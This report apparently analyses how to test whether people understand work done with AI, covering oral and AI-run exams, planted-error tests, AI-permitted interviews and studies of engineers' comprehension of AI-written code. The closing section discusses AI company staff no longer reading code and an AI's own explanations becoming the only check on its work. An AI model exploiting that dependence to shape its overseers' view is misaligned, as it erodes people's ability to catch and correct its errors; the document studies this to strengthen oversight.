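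Follow-up questions don't stop live help, because an assistant that can hear the first question can also answer the next one. Ipeirotis and Rizakos let students take their exam at home on camera, and acknowledge that they couldn't fully prevent a second AI from feeding students answers through a headset. Church, Drake and Harris (2025), in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education*, built an AI examiner for essays but would use it only in a supervised room, since students could otherwise paste in answers from another AI.

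### The conversational exam

In *The Conversational Exam*, Barba and Stegner (2026) describe a way to ask follow-up questions without examining students one at a time. They teach engineering students at George Washington University to do calculations in the programming language Python. For the exam, groups of five or six students sat around a table for half an hour, sharing their laptop screens. Each student in turn drew a question from a paper bag, read it aloud, and wrote code to answer it while explaining their reasoning. They had about two minutes for a basic question in the first round and three for a harder one in the second.

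One question required a matrix that multiplies the first number in a pair by 4 and halves the second, turning (5, 20) into (20, 10). If a student finished quickly, the examiner could ask for the matrix that reverses the change, which divides the first number by 4 and doubles the second. The examiner had a hint and an easier version for students who got stuck. Students could use AI to explain an error message or a concept in their notes, but not to write code, and an instructor monitored their screens.

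Barba and Stegner examined all 58 students in ten sessions over two days. The class averaged about 80% across two rounds of exams. The lowest ratings earned 25 points out of 100, so 80% corresponds to an average rating of 3.2 out of 4.

They also conclude that the exam was valid and that students couldn't fake their performance, but they didn't test either claim. They say it was clear during the sessions who had engaged with the course. They didn't compare the scores with another measure of the same students' ability, or report how closely two independent examiners would have agreed. Their argument is plausible, because the students had to write working code in front of three members of staff. But two short questions cover little of a course, and a student's score depends partly on which ones come out of the bag. Some students who answered badly called the random questions unfair.

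### Simulator tests for pilots and reactor operators

Licensing tests for dangerous jobs often combine several formats. In the United States, applicants for a pilot's certificate take a written test, answer an examiner's questions on the ground, and then fly with the examiner. Nuclear reactor operators take a written exam and an operating test, part of it in a simulator of the plant's control room. Examiners introduce faults, such as a failed pump or a false instrument reading, and watch what the operators do.

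Operators in a simulator exam have their normal instruments and written procedures, so they don't have to remember everything, but they must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, and choose the right response while conditions keep changing. This is closer than any interview to the real work of someone who steps in when a system fails. AI can help candidates study, but they have to work the controls themselves. Candidates are meant to prepare by practicing in the simulator, which undermines the test only if they learn the actual scenarios in advance.

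Someone can follow the right procedure without knowing why it works, which is a good reason to keep the written and oral parts. Skills also fade, and Engelhardt cites evidence that pilots' manual flying skills decay despite extensive training. Licensed reactor operators in the United States repeat the operating test every year.

A realistic control-room simulator is expensive, but software teams can often copy their system cheaply. The online shop could add a fault to a test copy of the payment code and have the engineer find the fault without AI. Engelhardt already sets quizzes like this, in which students diagnose a broken program in a locked-down browser.

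### Inconsistent examiners

An oral exam result can depend on the examiner. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (Challen and Zilles, 2026) cites a 2006 study of clinical exams for British physicians, in which the examiner's strictness alone changed about one pass-or-fail result in 25. *Explain Your Code* (Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion, 2026) describes an introductory course in which staff gave each student two five-minute oral exams, and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.34. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes interviews in other programming courses, where students liked the format but complained about inconsistent graders.

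The usual remedy is a script with a rubric, which lists what earns each mark. Ipeirotis and Rizakos cite research in which shared rubrics and criteria set in advance made oral exams more reliable. Ohmann and Novak (2025), in *A Multi-Institutional Assessment of Oral Exams in Software Courses*, conclude that oral exams are effective and practical for classes of about 20. Their exams were tightly scripted, with the examiner reading from a rubric. Students thought the exams assessed their knowledge well, but that doesn't show the scores were accurate.

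A rubric doesn't guarantee agreement either. Challen and Zilles cite a study in which 28 people used the same rubric to mark introductory programming assignments and hardly agreed. They also object that a tight script removes the flexibility that makes an oral exam useful. Barba and Stegner's prepared follow-ups are a reasonable compromise, because examiners can respond to an answer without inventing a question and a marking standard on the spot. However, candidates can prepare for those follow-ups if the list leaks.

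### Nerves, language and fluency

An anxious candidate may understand more than their answers show. In Ipeirotis and Rizakos's surveys, 83% of the first group and 63% of the second found the AI oral exam more stressful than a written one. Students may react better to human examiners. In *Oral Exams in Shift to Remote Learning* (2021), Sabin, Jin and Smith found that students in three courses reported more positive emotions, such as enjoyment and pride, than negative ones, such as anxiety. But research led by Sabin found that women, Black and Hispanic students, and some groups of first-generation students felt more stress than their classmates before oral exams.

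Working in a second language can also lower a score. One international student in New York said they sometimes struggled to express their thoughts in English under pressure, even when they knew the material. Extra time helps only if candidates feel free to use it. Barba and Stegner at first gave students with disabilities their extra minutes discreetly, but one student complained because they wanted to see the time on a clock.

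Fluent candidates may have an advantage. In Sarne and colleagues' typed exams, students who wrote more tended to score higher, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.44. This doesn't prove that the marker rewarded padding, because students who know more may have more to say. In New York, however, the student with the shortest conversation, at nine minutes, got the highest score in the group, and the student with the longest got one of the lowest.

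Examiners can reduce the advantage of fluency by asking for predictions with a definite answer. An engineer who says that the customer pays £95 has shown that she can trace the code, even if she hesitates, while one who talks smoothly about reliable payments without giving a figure has not shown this.

### The cost in staff time

Teachers at the workshop thought oral exams gave the strongest evidence of a student's own understanding. Their main objection was that oral exams were the hardest format to use in large classes. The table estimates the staff time for three sets of exams.

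| Format | Exams held | Staff hours | Staff minutes per exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barba and Stegner's group exam | 58 | 15 | 16 |
| Ohmann and Novak's oral final | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Two five-minute exams for each of 628 students | 1,256 | 180 | 9 |

The first row covers three staff working for five hours, but not the time spent writing 60 questions with solutions and follow-ups. Engelhardt expects ten-minute defences for a class of fifteen to take two and a half hours per assignment, or about 28 hours over a semester with eleven assignments. He thinks this is worthwhile for small classes but accepts that it wouldn't work for 300 students.

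Some teachers share the examining with assistants or test only some of the class. In one course of 200 students, a group of ten to fifteen teaching assistants reviewed code with every team, after practising together on earlier projects. Another teacher examines a few students each week without saying in advance who they will be. This gives everyone a reason to prepare, but provides no evidence about the students who aren't called.

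Scale is less of a problem for many employers. If KPMG Australia replaced each of its 20,000 or so internal tests a year with a ten-minute oral exam, the questioning would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the working time of two full-time examiners. The examiners would have to know the material, and staff would have to leave their work to attend. But a company that needs to check only the few people responsible for an important system can easily give each of them a ten-minute exam.

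### AI as the examiner

An AI can ask the questions and mark the answers far more cheaply than a person can. At New York University, Ipeirotis and Rizakos used a voice AI to question students about their projects and a case from the course, and three AI models then marked the transcripts. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40 at full price.

Challen and Zilles, at the University of Illinois, built a typed exam with two AI agents. One talks to the student, while the other holds the rubric, tracks what the student has shown, and tells the first what to ask next. The agent that talks to the student can't see the rubric, which makes it harder for students to extract the answers.

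Sarne and colleagues ran the largest trial, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Their AI asked each student three typed questions about specific lines of their own code. Students took the exam on locked-down computers in a room with cameras but no invigilator, and staff later watched samples of the recordings. The AI cost at most $1.37 per exam on average. Staff spent about six minutes per exam on setup, support and checks, and about 80 hours building the system.

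| Exam | Students | Agreement between AI markings | Human checks on the marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, voice | 73 | All three models gave the same score 29% and 49% of the time at first, then 74% and 86% after reading each other's reasons | Staff informally marked the first 36 exams; a rule for finding doubtful cases picked out 1 of the next 37 |
| Illinois, typed | 11 (41 attempts) | A second AI matched the original grade 35% of the time | None during the term; afterwards two people each marked ten attempts |
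| Bar-Ilan, typed | 247 (546 exams) | Five repeat markings fell within 5 points of each other in 44 of 50 exams | Staff read samples and decided appeals |

AI examiners can be predictable. In New York, the AI had instructions to choose one of eight cases at random but chose the same one in six of the first seven exams. A student who heard about this could have prepared that case. Ipeirotis and Rizakos fixed the problem by having ordinary code choose the case.

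Even a system that passes extensive tests can mark too generously. Before using their system with students, Challen and Zilles tried it on 11 simulated students, each an AI with a set level of knowledge or a way of cheating. They made up a scientific procedure for these tests so that the AI playing a weak student couldn't draw on what it already knew. The system passed all 619 automated checks.

The system then gave its top grade to 20 of 40 real attempts. When a different AI marked the complete transcripts, it gave that grade to only two. The original model was also stricter when it marked complete transcripts, so the difference came mainly from the marking method. During the conversation, the system sometimes gave students credit for ideas that its own questions had supplied. None of the original simulated students had knowledge that emerged only under detailed prompting. When Challen and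 Zilles added one who did, the system gave it the top grade.

### Why consistent marks can still be wrong

A mark can go wrong because of a mistake that all the markers share or one that a particular marker makes:

mark = student's understanding + shared error + marker's own error

Averaging several markers' scores can reduce their individual errors but not the errors they share, and markers who all make the same mistake will still agree with each other.

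Besides the examiner, the system at Bar-Ilan had a separate AI that marked the quality of the submitted code. Its marks were almost perfectly repeatable. When it marked 49 submissions five times each, no submission's scores varied by more than 3 points. But in the third exercise it deducted points from 148 of 216 students for a fault in a file that the course staff had supplied. Running it again would probably have produced the same wrong deductions. After students appealed, staff added 7 points to each affected student's code score.

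The models' agreement in New York is weaker evidence than the final percentages suggest, because the models had read each other's marks and reasons before revising their own. Ipeirotis and Rizakos think the models were responding to good arguments, but can't rule out that the models simply moved towards each other. Their rule sends an exam to a person when the models' final marks differ too much, so it can't catch a mistake that all three make.

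Comparing AI marks with human ones is a useful check, but human markers also disagree with each other. In Illinois, Challen and Zilles gave the same grade to only six of the ten attempts they both marked. In New York, the instructor's marks were closest to those of the most lenient model, but he accepted most of the stricter models' lower scores after reading their evidence. That evidence may have shown real gaps he had missed, or it may have been persuasive without being right.

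Sarne and colleagues compared the students' scores with their average grades in other courses. In the third exercise, the exam score had a 0.42 correlation with those grades, while the code-quality score had almost none. In the second exercise, more than 99% of the students scored at least 90 on the automatic tests of their code, but their exam scores ranged from 15 to 93. Students were allowed to use AI for the code, so the exam probably measured something about them that the code didn't.

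The exams may not have measured understanding of the code in particular, because good grades also reflect general ability, effort and skill with words. Controlling for answer length reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35. Students' scores on two of the exams had a correlation of only 0.31, close to the 0.34 for the human-run exams. The two exams covered different exercises, so some of the variation may reflect real differences in how well a student understood each one, but one 16-minute exam is still a weak basis for failing someone.

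Appeals can expose marks that are too low, but students have little reason to challenge a mark that is too high. Nobody in Illinois asked for a regrade, although the system had given too many top grades. In a comprehension check, an undeserved pass is often more dangerous than an undeserved fail. To find undeserved passes, people who understand the subject need to mark a random sample of passing exams without seeing the AI's scores. Sarne and colleagues plan a similar comparison, in which human examiners will independently mark exams across the full range of scores.

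## Can a test that allows AI still show what the person understands?

An engineer who approves AI-written payment code will usually have an assistant open while she reads it, so her employer may care most about how many faults the two find together. A test that forbids the assistant measures how well she does in conditions she will rarely face at work.

In an unsupervised test, a ban on AI also mainly restrains honest candidates. *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (Lodge, Bearman and colleagues, 2025), guidance written for Australia's Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), the higher education regulator, calls it "all but impossible" to detect AI use with certainty. If the examiner permits AI, everyone at least works under the same rules.

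However, a score earned with AI doesn't show whose understanding produced it. Jenney (2026), in *Tips for Using AI Tools in Technical Interviews*, describes interviews for a job at an AI start-up in which candidates could use as much AI as they liked. One candidate's solution worked, but he couldn't say what its first line did. About 20% of the candidates couldn't explain their solutions.

### When a joint score still separates people

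Suppose a candidate starts from the AI's answer to each question and then decides whether to change it. The expected score is:

joint score = a × (1 − w) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the share of questions the AI alone gets right, c is the candidate's chance of correcting a wrong answer, and w is the candidate's chance of changing a right answer to a wrong one. The table uses invented numbers. In it, a strong candidate corrects 70% of the AI's mistakes, a weak one corrects 10%, and neither changes any right answers.

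| AI alone | Strong candidate with AI | Weak candidate with AI | Gap on a 50-question test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 88% | 64% | 12 questions |
| 90% | 97% | 91% | 3 questions |
| 98% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 0.6 questions |

The two candidates understand as much in the bottom row as in the top one, but their scores no longer show which of them understands more. If the strong candidate also changes 5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones, her score in the bottom row falls to 94.5%, below the weak candidate's. Once the AI alone scores as high as the best human-AI pair, the safest strategy is to copy all its answers.

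*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so a physician who copied its answers would have outscored the typical physician who worked with it. A high score with AI on a test like that partly measures how willing the person is to defer to the model.

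With earlier chatbots, results depended more on the candidate's own judgement. In 2023, Georgia Tech let students in two online master's courses use any website during their proctored exams, while software logged the sites they visited. Joyner, Beda and colleagues (2024) found in *When Chatting Isn't Cheating* that between 6% and 34% of students opened an AI tool, depending on the exam. Those students scored about the same as the others, and class averages were no higher than before ChatGPT, although the questions had hardly changed.

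Joyner and colleagues also found a narrower range of scores among AI users, which we would expect if using a chatbot moved everyone's score towards the chatbot's own. But AI users were a minority, and a smaller group usually has a narrower range anyway. The middle half of scores was less spread out among AI users in only three of the six comparisons.

The researchers watched recordings of 20 exam sessions. Of the eight students who relied on ChatGPT throughout, the five who mostly accepted its answers scored about 4% below the class average, and the three who checked them against other sources scored about 2% above it. Eight students are too few to establish a pattern, and those who checked may have known more to begin with. The study was also done when copying a chatbot's answers earned roughly an average mark.

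### Linked problems

Examiners can try to make the AI fail more often by linking problems, so that each answer feeds into the next. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, and never catches its own mistakes, it completes n steps correctly with probability pⁿ. Over ten steps, it succeeds 35% of the time at p = 0.9 and 90% of the time at p = 0.99, so a modest improvement in the model can undo most of the protection.

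The main evidence for linking problems comes from *Designing AI-Resilient Assessments Using Interconnected Problems* (Ding, 2025). Students in a graduate Python course could use AI for homework, short knowledge checks and linked projects, but not in the proctored exams. Exam scores correlated more strongly with project scores (0.925) than with scores on the knowledge checks (0.671), which consisted of separate questions. Ding concludes that the projects were a more valid measure of what students understood.

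The study covers 117 students in three courses, but only this course had a proctored exam, so the comparison is based on 41 students. Ding reports no test of the difference between the two correlations. A standard calculation gives plausible ranges of about 0.86 to 0.96 for the projects and 0.46 to 0.81 for the knowledge checks, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

However, the knowledge checks may have predicted little simply because they were too easy, like some of the homework that Wang and colleagues studied. About 37 of the 41 students scored at least 90% on them. Harder separate questions might have predicted exam scores as well as the projects did. The standard deviation was 20 points, so the other four students must have included some very low scorers. In a class this small, a few students who hardly took part can account for much of any correlation.

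Even a perfect correlation between project and exam marks would not show that students had done the projects themselves. Suppose AI raised every student's project mark to 30 points above their exam mark. The correlation would be 1, because the students' order and the gaps between their marks would be the same in both. But a student who scored 30 in the exam would reach a project pass mark of 60. Correlation can support a claim about ranking, but a comprehension check usually has to establish whether a person reaches a standard.

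Some of the published figures also conflict. The abstract gives a correlation of 0.954 between the linked projects and the separate work, and 0.726 between the separate work and the exam. If the projects correlated at 0.925 with the exam, the first correlation could be no higher than about 0.93, so either the 0.954 describes different students or one of the figures is wrong. In another of the courses, the average for the linked project is 78.58 in the text and 89.66 in a table.

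Ding also offers a proof that linked problems resist AI, but the proof assumes that language models are bad at long chains of reasoning and lose track of long tasks. Claude's success on Anthropic's take-home test, a long task with many interacting parts, counts against that assumption. A linked project may still be a good way to teach, and it gives an examiner plenty to ask about, but its mark alone is weak evidence of who did the thinking.

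### Unfamiliar problems

An AI has no published solutions to imitate when a problem is new, which is why Anthropic turned to obscure programming puzzles. *VArsity* (2025) describes a similar attempt in electrical engineering, using problems written specially so that they couldn't have been in any model's training data. The AI answers still improved rapidly between GPT-4 in autumn 2023 and OpenAI's o1 in spring 2025. The newer models' mistakes often resembled students' mistakes, so a teacher couldn't easily tell whether a student had misunderstood the problem or copied a wrong answer from an AI.

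An AI may fail a question for a reason unrelated to understanding. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026), researchers gave AI models a new 21-question physics test. On one question, GPT-5.2 chose a wrong answer in 97% of attempts, although 87% of first-year physics students got it right. The cause was a quirk in the English translation. An examiner who keeps only the questions that AI gets wrong may collect many with similar quirks, and AI will stop getting them wrong when someone fixes the wording or a new model interprets it differently.

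### Finding the AI's mistakes

An examiner can give candidates AI output and ask what is wrong with it. El-boghdadi, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI Tools*, recommend letting computing students use AI for some take-home work and giving most of the marks for how they analyse and improve what it produced. They report no trial results, and the approach is weak for take-home work because a student can ask another AI to write the critique.

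Planting a known error makes the task easier to mark, and there is good evidence that planted errors reveal differences between people that ordinary joint scores miss. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

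| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups' scores differed by less than three points when the suggestions were right, but the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestions were wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of those mammograms wrong, so years of experience would be a poor substitute for the test. Each group was small, and real systems may make fewer or different mistakes.

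People with no special training also tend to accept wrong answers from AI. In Shaw and Nave's *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), participants solved short reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly set to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Participants accepted 93% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*. With incentives to be accurate, they rejected 42% of the wrong answers instead of 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. A candidate who wants to pass a test will therefore probably check the AI's answers more carefully than they would in ordinary work.

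Incentives don't help much if people lack the knowledge to check. Stevens Institute of Technology's *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study of 177 people learning statistics with a chatbot that made planned errors. They had a textbook and a search engine, and were offered a small bonus for reporting problems, yet they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who saw the errors got 25% to 30% of the related practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in a group that didn't. Some learners checked an answer only when it conflicted with what they already believed, which doesn't help a beginner much.

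Specialists can be much better at catching AI errors in their own field. In a 2026 trial of an AI system for heart patients (*A large language model for complex cardiology care*), cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of the system's responses, and the researchers found that the overseeing doctors usually identified them. Whether people catch AI errors seems to depend heavily on what they know and how plausible the error is, so the online shop can't use a result from logic puzzles to predict how its engineers will do.

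The shop could give its engineer 20 AI-written notes about the payment code, five of them containing a planted error. It would have to count false alarms as well as catches, because someone who objects to all 20 notes catches every error without understanding anything. Asking her to explain each objection would also help. Five errors give only a rough measure, since an engineer who catches half of such errors on average would catch at least four of the five about 19% of the time. The score would also tend to overstate how alert she is at work, where nobody tells her that a quarter of the notes are wrong.

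The more serious threat is a second AI that finds the errors for her. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) tested AI reviewers on sets of five Python functions, each with one planted bug. Some were textbook bugs, while others broke a professional convention that a reader couldn't infer from the code, such as how insurers divide an annual premium when a policy covers part of a year. Four models from three families found anywhere from none to all of the bugs, depending on the model family and how obscure the convention was.

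This suggests planting errors that break the company's own rules. But the engineer has to learn those rules from somewhere, and if they are in a document, she can give the AI that document. Better models will also find more of the errors that don't depend on local rules. A planted-error test therefore works best in a supervised room, where the examiner supplies the flawed AI output and candidates can't consult anything else. Such a test allows AI in the sense that candidates work with its output, but they have to judge that output unaided.

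### Coding interviews that permit AI

Some technology companies now allow AI in certain interviews. In October 2025, Meta began introducing a coding interview with a built-in AI assistant. According to an internal message that King quotes in *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview*, Meta made the change partly because the new format is closer to how developers work. Meta also expected it to make cheating with AI less effective, since a candidate gains little by secretly using a tool that everyone has.

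Entrepreneur's *Google Is Testing a New Rule That Could Transform Job Interviews* reports that Google planned a similar trial for the second half of 2026. Candidates would use an AI assistant to look for bugs in existing code and improve it, and interviewers would assess how they prompted the assistant, checked its output and debugged. Northeastern University's *Google’s AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026) describes an earlier version, in which a candidate had 45 minutes to review someone else's code and fix it by hand.

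Other companies test people on code they haven't seen before. GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* describes an interview in which candidates use the company's assistant to add a feature to an existing program, while interviewers watch how they navigate the code. Canva's *Yes, you can use AI in our interviews* explains that the design company's engineers read far more code than they write, and that its old interviews gave no evidence of how well candidates read code. Canva replaced those interviews with more complex and ambiguous problems.

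As with any other problem, a finished program shows little about the candidate if the assistant can find the bug, choose a sensible reading of an ambiguous request and test the result. Hume found this with Anthropic's take-home test.

An interviewer who watches a candidate use AI can still see some of the candidate's own understanding, such as when the candidate predicts what a change will do before running it or rejects a suggestion for a correct reason. Jenney's interviewers questioned candidates live, which is how they found out who couldn't explain their code. "AI fluency" is harder to interpret. Skill at prompting may be worth hiring for, but it depends on the tool as well as the person, and a candidate can write excellent prompts for code they don't understand.

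To learn whether any of these interviews helps it pick better engineers, a company has to compare interview scores with later performance.

### Why rules alone don't work

Many universities have tried allowing students to use AI for some purposes but not others, often with a traffic-light scale. Corbin, Dawson and Liu argue in *Talk is cheap* that this fails because it communicates rules without changing the task. For example, a teacher might allow AI only for editing a take-home essay. Corbin, Dawson and Liu call this a discursive change, according to Stuff South Africa's *Assessment in the age of AI* (2025), because it depends on students choosing to obey. Replacing the essay with a series of writing sessions in class would be a structural change, because it alters what students are able to do.

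Their argument is strong when a test has to support a conclusion about someone's ability. A student who had AI write the essay can hand in the same text as one who used it only for editing. Lodge and colleagues conclude that, in practice, allowing any AI use usually means allowing it for the whole task. Instructions are still useful to honest students who want to know what will help them learn. Carrigan (2026) also worries that structural reform will take so long, with so little money, that trust in qualifications could collapse first. He therefore wants universities to keep working on their rules while they redesign assessments, without letting the rules crowd out the redesign.

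The University of Sydney has built a policy around this distinction. Its "two-lane approach" divides assessments into secure ones, which students take in person under supervision, and open ones, which they do without supervision. Examiners may ban, limit or freely allow AI in secure assessments, but teachers may not ban or restrict it in open ones, because a restriction that nobody can enforce damages validity, according to the university's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*.

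Open assessments are mainly for learning, so teachers advise students on which uses of AI will help them. The university uses secure assessments to check what students have learned. It expects students who let AI do their open work to fail the secure assessments later. That will happen only if the secure assessments cover what the open ones were meant to teach, and if students can't pass them by cramming.

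The University of Sydney's *Education in the age of AI*, an August 2026 policy paper, proposes secure assessments at "progression points", where students must show important abilities before moving on to harder work. Graduation would be the last of these points. Students would have to reach a minimum standard on every required outcome, so a high mark in one area couldn't make up for a failure in another.

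Australian universities don't have to copy Sydney, but national standards require them to assure that students have achieved the stated learning outcomes. Lodge and colleagues, whose advice is not binding, describe three ways to do this:

- A university can spread supervised assessments across a whole degree. This needs fewer of them, but staff have to coordinate closely, and it suits professional degrees better than ones in which students choose most of their subjects.
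- It can put at least one secure task in every subject and make students pass it to pass the subject. This is quicker to introduce, but it means more supervision and relies on every teacher to design a secure task.
- It can combine the two, for instance by coordinating assessment within a major and securing the remaining subjects separately.

Sydney's policy and the regulator's guidance are not independent endorsements of the same idea, because Danny Liu of Sydney helped write the guidance. Phillip Dawson of Deakin also helped write it, and he and Liu both worked on *Talk is cheap*.

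Some teachers ask students to document how they used AI, including which suggestions they rejected and why, in the hope of avoiding more supervision. TEQSA's *Assuring quality learning in a gen AI-integrated future* (2026) encourages this as a way to learn, but warns that such records aren't sufficient evidence by default and that universities still need secure assessment. An AI can also write a convincing account of the suggestions a student supposedly rejected.

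*The off-ramp*, a critique of the two-lane approach, argues that only the secure lane will count when a university defends its degrees, and that this will harm inclusive education. It is largely right that only the secure lane will count, because the approach is designed that way. The harm to inclusion is a serious drawback, as it is for any in-person exam. Sydney's answer is to use secure assessments sparingly and in varied forms, with adjustments and more than one attempt, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

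An employer could apply the same division at less cost. The online shop could let its engineers use AI freely in training and practice quizzes, and keep no record of the scores. It could then give each engineer one supervised session, with planted errors and follow-up questions, before authorising them to approve payment code.

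## What changes when the AI being overseen can help its overseers pass?

The engineer who approves the online shop's payment code can ask for help from the AI that wrote it. Her job is to check that AI's work, but its explanation may be the only account of what the new code does. A student who asks an AI about inflation, by contrast, isn't responsible for checking the AI and can compare its answer with a textbook. If the engineer's AI has made a mistake, the same mistake can appear in the code, the explanation and the quiz she has to pass.

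### What people miss in code that an AI wrote for them

A comprehension check should show how well people understand the code they approve. Several experiments have measured this by letting participants program with AI and then testing them without it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software engineers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant, which would write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find faults, read code and explain concepts.

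The engineers who had used AI averaged about 50%. Those who hadn't averaged 67% according to the text of Anthropic's summary, but about 65% according to the description of its chart. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.) The paper gives the difference as 17% but also as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points and fits the chart better. Either way, the loss is substantial, and the AI group wasn't significantly faster.

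The gap was widest on questions about finding faults, which is the skill an overseer needs most. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How the engineers used AI | Engineers | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to check their own understanding | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
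| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed the work over | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix faults | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The twelve engineers in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the engineers without AI. The twelve in the last three averaged 33%. The groups are tiny, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more capable or curious ones may have chosen better. But a company might still want to test engineers' understanding, because the groups in the first and fourth rows both had the AI write their code, and the code would not reveal which engineers understood it.

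The pilot studies also showed how hard it is to run such a check. In the first, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin gave stricter warnings in the second, but about 25% still used it, some of them during the quiz. They solved the problem by moving to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

In a second experiment, reported in *More Code, Less Understanding?* by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, 69 students, researchers and professional developers did one task with AI and another without it. Straight after each task, they had up to twenty minutes to answer questions about their code, which they could look at but not show to an AI. The experiment has a more dramatic reputation than its results deserve. The newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, in *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?*, says that developers "struggled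 to explain code they had written twenty minutes earlier".

The median participant answered 87.5% of the questions correctly after using AI and 100% after working without it. After allowing for differences between people and tasks, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, so most people could still explain most of their code. The loss was much greater when students wrote a set of tests for an existing program, a task where AI helped a great deal. AI raised median completion from 42.5 to 100 out of 100, while the average share of correct answers fell from 93% to 55%. These figures are rough because only twelve students did this task, some with AI and some without.

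In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) used a test closer to an overseer's job. They planted faults in code after 35 participants had finished it, then asked the participants to find them unaided. On average, people found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written themselves, 80% in code they had produced with AI, and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Producing code with AI therefore taught them something about it, but less than writing it did. Memory explains part of the difference, because participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in their own work and 34% in the AI-assisted work.

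The code in the first two cases had passed its tests before the researchers planted the faults, so neither group's weaknesses would have shown in the finished product. The company also could not rely on asking people how well they understood, because 18 of the 33 participants who rated their understanding gave the same rating to both pieces of code.

The results are similar for coding agents, which edit the code directly instead of answering questions in a chat. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computing students built a game website, some with an agent and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished more of the task but understood their own code much less. Among the agent users, weaker programmers wrote code as accurate as that of stronger programmers but scored lower on the questions about it.

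In *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming* (2025), 18 graduate students added features to an existing program with and without GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Their code passed more tests when they used Copilot, and their comprehension scores didn't differ. A study this small could miss a moderate effect on comprehension. People may also lose less comprehension when somebody else wrote most of the code anyway.

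Some of these experiments used models that are weak by late 2026 standards, and it isn't clear how better models would change the results. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to cause a larger loss because people using them have to think less about what to ask. Oertel and colleagues point out that a better model might write code closer to what people expect, which would make the code easier to follow.

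### Staff who have stopped reading the code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. By mid-2026 Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and Claude was writing more than 80% of the code they added to the company's main codebase. At that volume, reading all the code becomes impractical, and some staff at AI companies say they no longer do.

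*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) collects several statements from AI company staff. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he and his colleagues were becoming dependent on the models even to see what was going on, and that "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, said that staff had no real choice but to have a second copy of the company's Astra model read the first copy's output. He thought people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier.

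These remarks come from three people, so they don't show how common the habit is. Selsam was also arguing a position, in a personal statement about the risks of AI. Someone can understand a system's design without reading every line, as managers of large software teams have always had to. But those managers could ask the human programmer who wrote a puzzling part. At these companies, AI increasingly writes the code, and staff who want to know what it did may have to ask the AI itself.

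### Six ways the AI can take over the check

In the payment code discussed earlier, a changed order total produces a new reference number, and the bank charges the customer again. The AI that wrote the code might miss this and state in its explanation that the bank ignores all repeated requests.

If the engineer had written the code herself, she would have had to find out how the bank treats repeats, and might well have discovered the problem while testing. So companies could once treat having written the code as decent evidence of understanding it, but they lose that evidence when the AI writes it.

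Reading the code could replace some of it, because she would check for herself what the code does. But the AI also offers an explanation, which is shorter and easier to read. If she reads only that, everything she knows about the change comes from the AI, including its mistake about the bank. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took similar shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

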